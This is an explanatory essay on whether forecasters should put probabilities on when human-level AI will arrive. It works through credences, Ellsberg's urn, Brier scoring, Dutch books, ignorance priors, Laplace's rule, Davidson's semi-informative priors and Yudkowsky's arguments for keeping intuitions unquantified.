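# Whether to put a probability on AI timelines when you do not know

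## What a probability for an AI timeline means

An AI timeline is a person's view of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Governments, AI companies, charities and people choosing a career rely on such views, and they often ask how likely a given level is by a given date, such as human-level AI by 2035. Many people asked this feel that the honest answer is "I don't know". Whether that is a good answer depends on what a probability would mean here and what the speaker means by not giving one.

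Suppose a forecaster answers "42%". That number is a credence, meaning her degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). It describes her state of mind given what she knows, so two sensible people with different knowledge can hold different credences in the same claim. A credence for one year is also only a slice of something larger. A distribution assigns credence across all possible arrival dates, "never" included. Here is a small invented one for a forecaster in late 2026:

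| Arrival of human-level AI | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 20% | 30% |
| 2033 to 2035 | 12% | 42% |
| 2036 to 2038 | 8% | 50% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 22% | 72% |
| 2051 to 2080 | 18% | 90% |
| after 2080, or never | 10% | 100% |

The 42% is the forecaster's total probability that AI arrives by the end of 2035. Her median is the end of 2038, the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely. Her 80% interval runs from the end of 2028, by which she thinks arrival is 10% likely, to the end of 2080, by which she thinks it is 90% likely. She gives the remaining 20% to AI arriving outside that interval or never. The most likely single years are 2029 to 2032, at 5% each, but she thinks it 70% likely that AI arrives after 2032 or not at all.

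The table also shows how her answer should change as time passes. If 2032 ends without human-level AI, she should remove the 30 points she had put on arrival by then. That leaves 70 points, 12 of them on 2033 to 2035, so her credence in arrival by 2035 should fall to 12/70, or about 17%, unless she has learned something else.

Forecasters' timelines tend to have an early peak and a long tail. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. His distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different threshold, has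 a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The spread across forecasters is wider than the spread within most individual forecasts.

### Three meanings of "I don't know"

A person with a distribution like Kokotajlo's could fairly say "I don't know when". Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this undersells the information in the distribution but is still a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five. Here "I don't know" loosely describes a wide distribution. The speaker can still say whether the chance of arrival by 2035 is above 5%, and can object to a plan that works only if nothing happens before 2050.

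Other people have a distribution and keep it to themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses this case in *I don't know* (2006), an edited chat transcript. His correspondent asks how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen, and Yudkowsky says 10 to 1000. The correspondent thinks it safer to say "I don't know", because people will treat the guess as a promise and complain when it turns out wrong. Yudkowsky grants that the phrase can be the right thing to tell a boss, or a listener who would mistake a guess for knowledge, but he describes it as "always something to say, not to think". He also accepts it as shorthand between people with the same relevant knowledge. If asked the name of a stranger outside, he could guess from his knowledge of which names are common, but his correspondent has that knowledge too, so he has nothing to add.

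Someone may also have no distribution at all, because she looks at the evidence and finds no set of numbers she would defend against the alternatives. Yudkowsky's advice to a person with no evidence is to use an ignorance prior, a starting distribution that spreads credence evenly across the possibilities. That works well enough for the colours in a bag if one knows how many colours there are, but it is less clear what "evenly" means for arrival dates. Spreading credence evenly over the hundred years from the start of 2027 gives arrival by the end of 2035 a probability of 9%. Spreading it evenly over the *scale* of the wait, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years gets as much credence as a wait of 10 to 100, gives about 48%. Ignorance by itself does not favour either method. A person who sees this and has no other reason to choose one means something quite different by "I don't know" than Kokotajlo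 would.

### Ellsberg's urn

Decision theorists commonly distinguish risk, where the chances are known, as with a fair die, from deep uncertainty, where the evidence does not settle which probabilities or which model to use. Deep uncertainty is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921, as did John Maynard Keynes.

The best-known illustration comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. Someone will draw one ball, and you have two choices to make:

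- Would you rather win $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black?
- Would you rather win $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

Most people pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Each pick seems reasonable. A bet on red wins with 30 of the 90 balls, while a bet on black might win with none. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with 60 balls, while a bet on "red or yellow" might win with as few as 30.

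No single probability for black explains both picks. Red has probability 1/3, so if black has probability *b*, yellow has 2/3 − *b*. Preferring red to black makes sense only if *b* is below 1/3. "Black or yellow" has probability 2/3, and "red or yellow" has 1/3 + 2/3 − *b*, which is 1 − *b*. Preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which means *b* must be above 1/3. A minority of people make the opposite choice in both cases, and no value of *b* explains their picks either.

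These picks break the axioms of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory had become the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if they had a definite probability for every event. Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people do not want to obey them here. He put such bets to some of the leading theorists of the day and gave them time to reflect. Some never broke the axioms, some broke them and felt guilty, and others, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, broke them and stood by their choices. On Ellsberg's reading, these people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

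The same probability can reflect different states of knowledge. A person may say 1/3 for red because she knows the count, and 1/3 for black because she has no reason to favor black or yellow. A commenter on *I don't know* raised the same puzzle, saying that a credence of 1/6 might be right for both a die roll and ancient life on Mars, yet the two feel nothing alike. Yudkowsky replied that you should bet at the same odds in either case, but that the two numbers differ in how easily new evidence would shift them, and so in how much it is worth looking for more. This difference is real, and a forecaster who says only "42%" leaves it out, though Ellsberg and Yudkowsky would disagree about whether it is the only one.

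The 42% for 2035 is more like the credence in black than the credence in red. If anything, the urn is the easier case, because the chooser knows how many balls there are and which colours are possible, and anyone can empty the urn afterwards and count the balls.

### Checking a forecaster's numbers

Even if credences describe a state of mind, there are two common ways to check them for error, and both require known outcomes.

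A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she gives 70% to each of 50 claims, about 35 should turn out true. If only 25 do, she was overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

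The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. If human-level AI arrives by 2035, the forecaster who said 42% scores (1 − 0.42)², or about 0.34. If it does not, she scores 0.42², or about 0.18. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

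The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were gaming the scoring system instead of saying what they believed. His formula removes the incentive to do this. If your credence is *p* and you state *q*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Your choice of *q* doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen your expected score.

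Brier's worked example used ten rain forecasts. His version of the score adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill at telling wet periods from dry ones. A longer series of 85 forecasts gave Brier enough cases to compare the stated chances with how often rain fell. The two were related, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

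### Why AI timelines are a hard case

Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of when it arrives can't be checked against many similar cases, as a weather office's rain forecasts can. Suppose one forecaster gives a 42% chance that it arrives by 2035 and another gives 10%. If it does arrive by then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.34 and 0.81. The second forecaster looks much worse, but events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, and a single outcome cannot show whether this was one of those times. Forecasters of AI can build a record on smaller questions, such as next year's test results, but it takes a further argument to show that skill at those questions carries over to predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

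AI timeline forecasts also take a long time to check. Brier's colleagues at the US Weather Bureau tested his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, so they could learn from a mistake within a day. A forecast for the end of 2035 takes nine years to settle, and the upper end of the 80% interval in the table is 2080. People who want to prepare for advanced AI need the forecast long before anyone can score it.

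"Human-level AI", the phrase in the opening question, has no agreed meaning. One survey of AI researchers asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other forecasters have predicted when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, uses AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The same person can have quite different median dates for these. Ord adds that even someone with a favourite definition may be unable to name the year in which AI met it, just as hikers climbing into a cloud can't point to the step that took them inside. The concept is useful for planning when such AI is far off, but less useful as it gets close, and Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* has already argued that current systems count as artificial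 general intelligence. This vagueness makes forecasts awkward to score, because a Brier score needs each outcome recorded as a 1 or a 0.

A last difficulty is that the method behind a forecast may be wrong. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a report that used facts about biology to estimate the computation needed for human-level AI. Its median was 2050, with wide intervals on both sides. Yudkowsky (2021) argued in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that if the approach is wrong, blending the results of several versions of it leaves the same error with a wider interval. He thinks timing AI is "just plain hard". One can accept his general point and still think him too harsh on that report. A model's interval covers the uncertainty the modeller put in, but the chance that the whole model is mistaken has to come from the forecaster's own judgement. This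 is also deep uncertainty, and the forecaster doesn't even have a known number of balls to reason from.

People disagree about what the forecaster should do when somebody asks her about 2035. Some say she should state a probability anyway, because she has to act on some view and a number lets others examine it. Others think she can hold a view and plan by it, but should not state the number where doing so would mislead people or do harm. Others say the honest answer is a range, such as 15% to 60%, with no figure inside it preferred to the rest. And some would leave probabilities out of policy and look for measures that work tolerably well whether AI comes in 2028 or 2080.

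## The case for always stating a probability

Suppose a minister asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2035, and an adviser replies that it is possible. Her answer can't be proved wrong, whether AGI arrives in 2031 or still hasn't arrived in 2060. The minister can't tell whether she is more worried than another adviser who also says "possible", and she may go on using the word even if her own confidence rises from 10% to 50% over the next year. If she says 42% instead, the minister can compare her with someone who says 10%, ask what would move her to 60%, and calculate her Brier score once the outcome is known.

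Those who think a forecaster should always give a number rely on this contrast. They also argue that she will have to act as if she had a number anyway.

### Words and percentages

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that percentages express uncertainty more precisely than words. He imagines that space agencies ask experts whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts find that the planned rockets have fatal flaws and that better ones would take decades to invent. They have no mathematical model, only a sense of how the problems add up, and their leader reports that a landing by 2050 is unlikely. Nobody would object to that report, but the agencies would act differently at 5% than at 25%, so they ask how unlikely it is. She answers "very unlikely", but the same phrase has to cover a trip to Pluto by 2050, which is just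 about imaginable, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new physics. She could invent finer phrases and hope that everybody reads them the same way. Whole percentages would instead give her about a hundred options, rather than just "likely" and "unlikely", in an order her listeners already know.

Alexander defends stating a probability against the common objection that the number claims too much. An estimate of 45.11782% for the chance of a Mars landing would sound mad, and it isn't obvious why 45% is any better, since one can't check it the way one can check a probability about balls in an urn by drawing them. Alexander replies that people who use probabilities often tend to be well calibrated, and he mentions research in which even the last digit of very good forecasters' estimates carried information. He also thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the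 number is for. A probability describes the balance between the outcomes and leaves out how much you know about them. You should therefore say 50% for heads both with a fair coin and with a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way. The same applies to the 1/3 for red and for black in Ellsberg's urn.

Alexander points out that ordinary answers also don't show how much evidence is behind them. He says "no" when asked if vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies. He also says "no" when asked if drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever proposed it and it would be weird if it were true. A listener who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. A bare "42%" likewise needs a follow-up question before anyone plans around it.

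Critics also complain that people quote probabilities instead of reasoning. Alexander's example is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. Citing that figure is like citing climatologists' belief that global warming is real. Although it isn't an argument, it shows what a knowledgeable person concluded after weighing the arguments, which anyone interested can read.

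Alexander defends putting probabilities on one-off events, which some people say have none. In Alexander's example, Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events the team puts at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and the team's figures rise and fall with the news by about the right amount. An oil trader who relied on them would do better over the years than one who added five points each time or picked numbers at random. If a critic still insists that 17% isn't really the chance of impeachment, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

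That seems a good answer to the view that such numbers are meaningless. It is a weaker defense of the 42% on AGI, because the trader has reason to trust the 17% only if the team has a record on many similar questions, and nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. He still thinks a probability is the best way to report a lightly held opinion, because the alternative is to report the same opinion more vaguely.

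### Having to act

Yudkowsky's argument in *I don't know* is mostly about decisions. A person who says she doesn't know whether cryonics (freezing bodies after death in the hope of later revival) works must still either sign up or not, and she probably won't. He thinks people usually use "I don't know" as an easily defended cover for doing whatever they felt like doing, without examining their own guess or noticing that they had made one. Similarly, when an employee avoids a question to stay out of trouble, his boss still has to act, but without whatever the employee knew.

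Yudkowsky makes this argument even for a question on which nobody has evidence, such as the name of an alien. Someone might settle on "Vkktor Blackdawn" because it sounds cool. That name is as improbable as any other, so she is mistaken if she gives it more credence than the rest, and Yudkowsky can honestly tell her not to bet on it. Similarly, people with no idea when AGI will arrive know enough to tell a stranger he is overconfident if he is sure it will come in March 2031 and can't say why.

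Yudkowsky returns to the unseen apple tree to argue that a person has probabilities whether or not she admits it. He would gladly risk one dollar to win a million if the tree has fewer than 20 apples, and he concludes that he gives "fewer than 20" a significant probability. But the bet shows only that his probability is above about one in a million. To learn more, his correspondent would have to offer worse and worse odds until Yudkowsky stopped accepting, and assume that he has one definite stopping point.

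### The Dutch book argument

In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on betting prices. On his account, your credence that AGI arrives by 2035 is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise. If your prices for different tickets break the rules of probability, somebody can make a set of bets with you, called a Dutch book, that loses you money whatever happens.

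Suppose a man pays $0.60 for the ticket on AGI by 2035, and $0.50 for a second ticket that pays $1 if AGI has not arrived by then. He has spent $1.10, and exactly one ticket will pay.

| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on AGI, bought for $0.60 | gains $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
| Ticket against AGI, bought for $0.50 | loses $0.50 | gains $0.50 |
| Both together | loses $0.10 | loses $0.10 |

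He can see his mistake without learning anything about AI. Prices that are too low also guarantee him a loss if he is willing to sell at them. If he sells the two tickets for $0.30 and $0.50, he takes in $0.80 and must pay out $1. In general, if he will buy or sell one ticket at price *a* and the other at price *b*, he avoids a sure loss only when *a* + *b* = 1.

By the same reasoning, forecasts for different years should be consistent with each other, though people often give them separately. The invented forecaster with the 42% gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 20% for 2029 to 2032, and 12% for 2033 to 2035. Suppose she buys a ticket on each of those periods at those prices, for $0.42 in all, and on another day sells a ticket on "by 2035" for $0.35. If AGI arrives by then, she collects $1 on one of her tickets and pays out $1 on the one she sold. If it doesn't, no ticket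 pays, so she loses $0.07 either way.

So anyone who states exact probabilities should make them consistent with each other. But the argument doesn't determine which probabilities to state, since prices of $0.01 and $0.99 pass the test in either order.

The argument also applies only to people who post prices, and it assumes that they buy and sell at the same price. Someone could offer to buy the ticket on AGI at $0.30 or less, sell it at $0.60 or more, and do neither in between. Nobody could make a Dutch book against her, though she has named no single probability. Bets on AGI have a further problem of their own. If she expects money to be worth much less to her once AGI exists, she will pay less for the ticket, and her price will understate her credence.

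Defenders of single numbers reply that people often have to choose. A commenter on *I don't know* gives an example. Suppose you assign a probability of 1/6 both to rolling a six and to ancient life on Mars. A gunman will either roll a die and shoot you if it comes up six, or check Mars and shoot you if there was ever life there. The commenter argues that if you care which he does, you don't really hold both probabilities at 1/6. Yudkowsky, who would also bet at the same odds on both, adds that people generally regard the dislike of unknown odds as a bias.

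If you were forced at gunpoint to choose, you would, but that doesn't show that you consulted a probability. Ellsberg's subjects also chose readily, and no single probability explained their choices. Savage's theorem derives credences from preferences, but only from preferences that satisfy its axioms, which those choices violate. The Dutch book argument gives a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but a much weaker reason to have exact ones.

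### From ignorance to a number

A person who accepts that she should have exact credences still needs a way to arrive at them. Alexander says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, but he adds that nobody is in that position. Everyone knows, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that alone should lower the probability.

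But the 50% follows from the principle of indifference, under which you give equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. AGI by 2035 gets a half if the possibilities are "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035", but a third if they are "by 2035", "2036 to 2080" and "later or never". A person who knows nothing about AI has no reason to choose one list over the other.

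With dates, there are many more ways to describe the possibilities. Spreading probability evenly over the years and spreading it evenly over the scale of the wait give different answers about 2035, and their medians are just as far apart. Laplace's rule gives a later median than either. All three measure the wait from the end of 2026.

If we assume AGI will arrive within 100 years and spread the probability evenly, each year gets 1/100. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then *t*/100, which reaches one half at *t* = 50, so the median arrival year is 2076.

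If the wait is between 1 and 100 years and the probability is spread evenly over its logarithm, each doubling of the wait is equally likely to contain the arrival. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then log *t* / log 100. This reaches one half when *t* is the square root of 100, which is 10, so the median arrival year is 2036.

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise after *n* sunrises and no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is known as **Laplace's rule**. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add one sunrise and one failure to the record.

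For AGI the record is one of failures. People usually date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 there have been 70 years without success. Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in any year. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the probability of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that *k* more years will pass without AGI, given that *n* already have:

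(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

With *n* = 70 this is 71/(71 + *k*), which falls to one half at *k* = 71. The median is 2097.

| Starting assumption | Median | Chance by the end of 2035 | Chance of no AGI within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the next 100 years | 2076 | 9% | 0% |
| Even over the logarithm of 1 to 100 years | 2036 | 48% | 0% |
| Laplace's rule after 70 failures | 2097 | 11% | 42% |

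The median also depends on the limits chosen. If the shortest wait in the logarithmic version is a month rather than a year, the median moves to late 2029. If instead the longest wait is 1,000 years, it moves to 2058. One could also spread credence evenly over the speed of progress, measured as the share of the remaining distance that researchers cover each year, from 1/100 to all of it. The median wait is then just under two years.

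Each of these methods requires an assumption about the world. To spread credence evenly over a century, you have to be certain that AGI will come within it. Laplace's rule assumes that a year of research in 1960 was as likely to produce AGI as a year of research now. A person might have good reasons for such assumptions, but knowing nothing doesn't justify them.

A commenter on *I don't know* asked why stating an ignorance prior is any better than saying "I don't know", when all it adds is a number with no necessary connection to reality. There is a decent reply if the question is which of six indistinguishable boxes holds a prize, because everyone would give the same prior of one in six. For the arrival of AGI, people could honestly give very different priors, and a listener who heard only one would mainly learn which formula the speaker had used.

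### Semi-informative priors

The most careful attempt to constrain this choice is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asks what someone who went into isolation in 1956 should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive. Each year she hears how many researchers worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that they have not built AGI. She hears nothing about how capable the systems are or how they work.

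Laplace's rule gives her about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, and the rule's estimates for the start of AI research show why. With no failures yet on record, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. No one at Dartmouth should have believed that, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule's estimates also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

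His remedy is to treat Laplace's rule as one member of a family, and to choose a better member. Four inputs pick it out:

- the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first attempt succeeds (Laplace's rule puts it at 1/2)
- the number of *virtual successes*, which governs how fast failures lower the estimate
- the date at which one starts counting failures
- what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power

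The first-trial probability matters most. Suppose it is 1/*N*, with one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule. After *n* failures, the chance that the next *k* attempts all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. In the table below, the middle column shows Davidson's results as of the end of 2020, after 64 failed years. The last column shows the results of the same formula as of the end of 2026, after 70 failed years.

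| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Median, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3095 |

Davidson uses historical comparisons to choose among these rows. He lists 11 successful efforts in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. The rarity of technologies that have transformed work and society suggests a first-trial probability below about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, but uses them to arrive at a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

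That gives about 4% by 2036 if each calendar year counts as an attempt. His central figure rises to 8% if attempts depend on the growth of research effort, and to 15% if they depend on the growth of computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly, which would mean many attempts in a few years. He then combines the three versions, giving each 30% of the weight and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an illustrated guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). It gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives before about 2044 and puts the median after 2100.

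The isolated observer mainly gets a better idea of how much decades of failure should change her estimate. In Davidson's example, you arrive in a foreign country and see ten dry days. If you started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day, you should now say 1/12. If you started at 1/50, you should now say 1/60, which is hardly a change. The less you expected early success, the less its absence should change your estimate. So the failure of researchers since 1956 is not enough by itself to justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. To go that low, she needs to have expected, before they began, that the job would take hundreds or thousands of years. She could not have reached this useful result with words like "unlikely".

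The method still requires judgement calls. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of comparison cases greatly affects the conclusion. A commenter on the *Grokking* post calls the model useless, arguing that nothing in the history of AI was clearly a "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. This is too harsh if the first-trial probability just records how hard the task looked at the outset, though no fact about 1956 determines that number.

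Davidson excluded evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Someone using his prior now should add that evidence back, including everything that has happened since he wrote, and for many people it will count for far more than the prior.

### Humbali's argument

Even if no starting distribution is neutral, it might still seem that doubt should move an estimate in a particular direction. People who expect AGI early are often told that they should be less certain and so move their dates later. Yudkowsky discusses this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through Humbali, an invented character who prides himself on humility and loses every argument. But Yudkowsky says he had recently met someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he would not shift his view towards the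 Open Philanthropy report, which had a median of 2050. He adds that Open Philanthropy itself had not argued this way.

Humbali first gets the character Eliezer to admit that he behaves like someone whose median falls well before 2050. Humbali says an early median packs more probability into each of the next few years, so the distribution is less spread out and has lower *entropy*. For credence spread evenly over a number of years, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so 30 years gives 4.9 bits and 100 years gives 6.6. More entropy means more uncertainty. Humbali concludes that because Eliezer might be wrong, he should spread his credence out, which will push his median later.

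Yudkowsky stops the dialogue here and asks readers to find the mistake themselves. The exercise is worth trying because the entropy arithmetic is correct.

His reply is that the argument proves too much. Someone might note that humans have been around for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, guess that it will take about as long again, and so put her median 50,000 years away. If she spreads her credence evenly over 100,000 years, her distribution has 16.6 bits of entropy, which is so high that she is extraordinarily humble by Humbali's standard. But she is also 99% sure that nobody will build AGI in the next 1,000 years, and Humbali admits that he would call this overconfident. The exact percentage depends on the shape of the distribution (a formula like Laplace's gives about 98%), but any ordinary long-tailed distribution with that median gives a similar figure.

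Humbali then retreats to the claim that a forecast with a median about 30 years away, and most of its probability within the next century, is about as uncertain as anyone can be. A later median, he says, would mean claiming that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean claiming that it probably will. He doesn't notice that the same argument works for any number of years, because a median is the date that AGI is as likely to arrive before as after. When Eliezer asks whether he should instead move towards the views of the average person on Earth, Humbali says no, Eliezer should move towards the views of Humbali and his friends.

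So doubt about a forecast should move you towards what you would believe without that forecast, which could be earlier or later. Suppose the forecaster who gives 42% by 2035 and a median of 2038 decides there is a 20% chance that her reasoning is worthless. If she would then fall back on an even spread over the next century, her probability by 2035 drops to 35% and her median moves to about 2043. If she would fall back on the logarithmic version, the same doubt raises her probability to 43% and moves her median very slightly earlier.

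People with early dates still can't ignore doubt. If someone has put nearly all her credence on the next three years, almost any fallback she could choose will have a later median than hers, so Humbali's advice is right for her even though his reason for it is wrong. People may also have specific evidence that they are biased in one direction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer says he moves his own dates a little later because he has noticed that events tend to take longer than he expects. Unlike the general warning that he might be wrong, this pattern is a reason to think he errs in a known direction.

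The exchange is also awkward for people who defend stating a number. In 2006 Yudkowsky advised people without evidence to use an ignorance prior. By 2021 he was showing that a distribution can spread credence very evenly over the years and still be a bold claim. In the later dialogue he says that a wise forecaster facing such a problem will admit that her probabilities are intuitive and won't expect them to be very good. This position is more modest, and it no longer relies on a neutral method to make the number right.

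### Arguing over the prior

Defenders of numbers can accept all of this. They can say that everyone who plans around AGI treats some dates as more likely than others, that there is no formula for choosing these likelihoods, and that people should therefore state their choices openly. Davidson published a tool in which readers can enter their own inputs. Two people who put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 1.5% and 9% can use it to find that they may disagree only about whether the first-trial probability was nearer 1/1000 or 1/100. They can then argue about which past projects AGI most resembles, and one of them may change her mind.

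Laying out the inputs behind a probability helps only if some readers check them, and it risks impressing people more than it informs them. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky worries that readers will give a report more authority because it is long, careful and full of alternative calculations, even when they should throw it out.

But defenders of stating a probability would reply that people may make the same assumptions without giving a number, and that those assumptions are then harder to question. A person who tells the minister that AGI is "a long way off" may also be relying on 70 years of failure, or on a guess about how hard the problem looked in 1956. If she gave 2% and showed how she got it, the minister could ask why she started at 1/300.

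## The case for holding a view but not voicing a number

When the adviser shows the minister how she got from 1/300 to 2%, the minister can question the 1/300, but both of them may also come away believing the 2%. Yudkowsky takes this risk seriously enough to keep his own numbers to himself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He says he has avoided translating his intuitions about AGI into probabilities because he fears the stated figures would be stupider than the intuitions. He also worries about his listeners, because he has found AGI timelines bad for mental health and other people seem to cope with them worse than he does.

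This position is surprising from someone who was once willing to guess the number of apples on a tree he hadn't seen, though his complaint in 2006 was mostly about people who avoided examining their own guess. By 2021 he has a guess about AI timelines, and he concedes that his conduct seems to imply a median well before 2050. He denies only that expressing the guess in numbers would improve it.

### Catching a ball

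Yudkowsky had made the general argument in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). A fielder trying to catch a ball shouldn't assign a probability to each patch of grass, revise it at every glance and calculate the best instructions for her legs. Her brain has better methods, and they don't use words. The laws of probability still apply to her, and if she bet on where the ball would land, inconsistent answers could cost her money in a Dutch book. But she can't do the calculations they require, and catching the ball matters more than being consistent.

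His working rule is "Numbers should come from numbers." People with relevant statistics should use them, since people are terrible at statistics by feel. Those with only a feeling should usually say "maybe" or "probably". If they turn that feeling into "one in a thousand", they shouldn't expect such events to happen one time in a thousand.

His main example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had written papers showing that it could not destroy the world. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that those papers contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least one in a million, and the speaker concluded that nobody should switch the machine on yet. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong but objected to the numbers,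 because they gave shaky reasoning an air of authority. They also made it seem that another safety paper could lower the risk, although "the analysis might be wrong" applies equally to every possible paper. He would rather people debate the general rule of banning experiments whenever the safety argument is less than certain, because they would then think of more past cases and consequences.

Inventing numbers still has some use. The multiplication shows how quickly the probability falls when two unlikely things must both happen, which a gut feeling about the collider may miss. Yudkowsky grants that numbers can expose such mistakes, and he uses them to expose one of his own. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider does. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world"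 and be wrong only once. He leaves the conflict unresolved because he thinks changing one belief to match the other would make him more consistent but not more accurate. That seems reasonable, but he needed the numbers to find the conflict.

A fielder also has practice that AGI forecasters lack, because she has tried to catch thousands of balls and seen each time whether she was right. Without that practice, there is less reason to think a forecaster's wordless intuition about when AGI will arrive is any good either. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that he had watched many forecasts fail and learned which kinds of reasoning go wrong. That might well make him good at spotting bad forecasts, but it gives him much less practice at making good ones.

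### Moravec's forecast

The forecast Yudkowsky returns to most is by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated from the retina, the part of the brain whose computing is best understood, that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He then extended the historical trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach this level around 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec concludes that human-level AI should also arrive around 2010, and adds that even a thousandfold error would move the date by only ten years.

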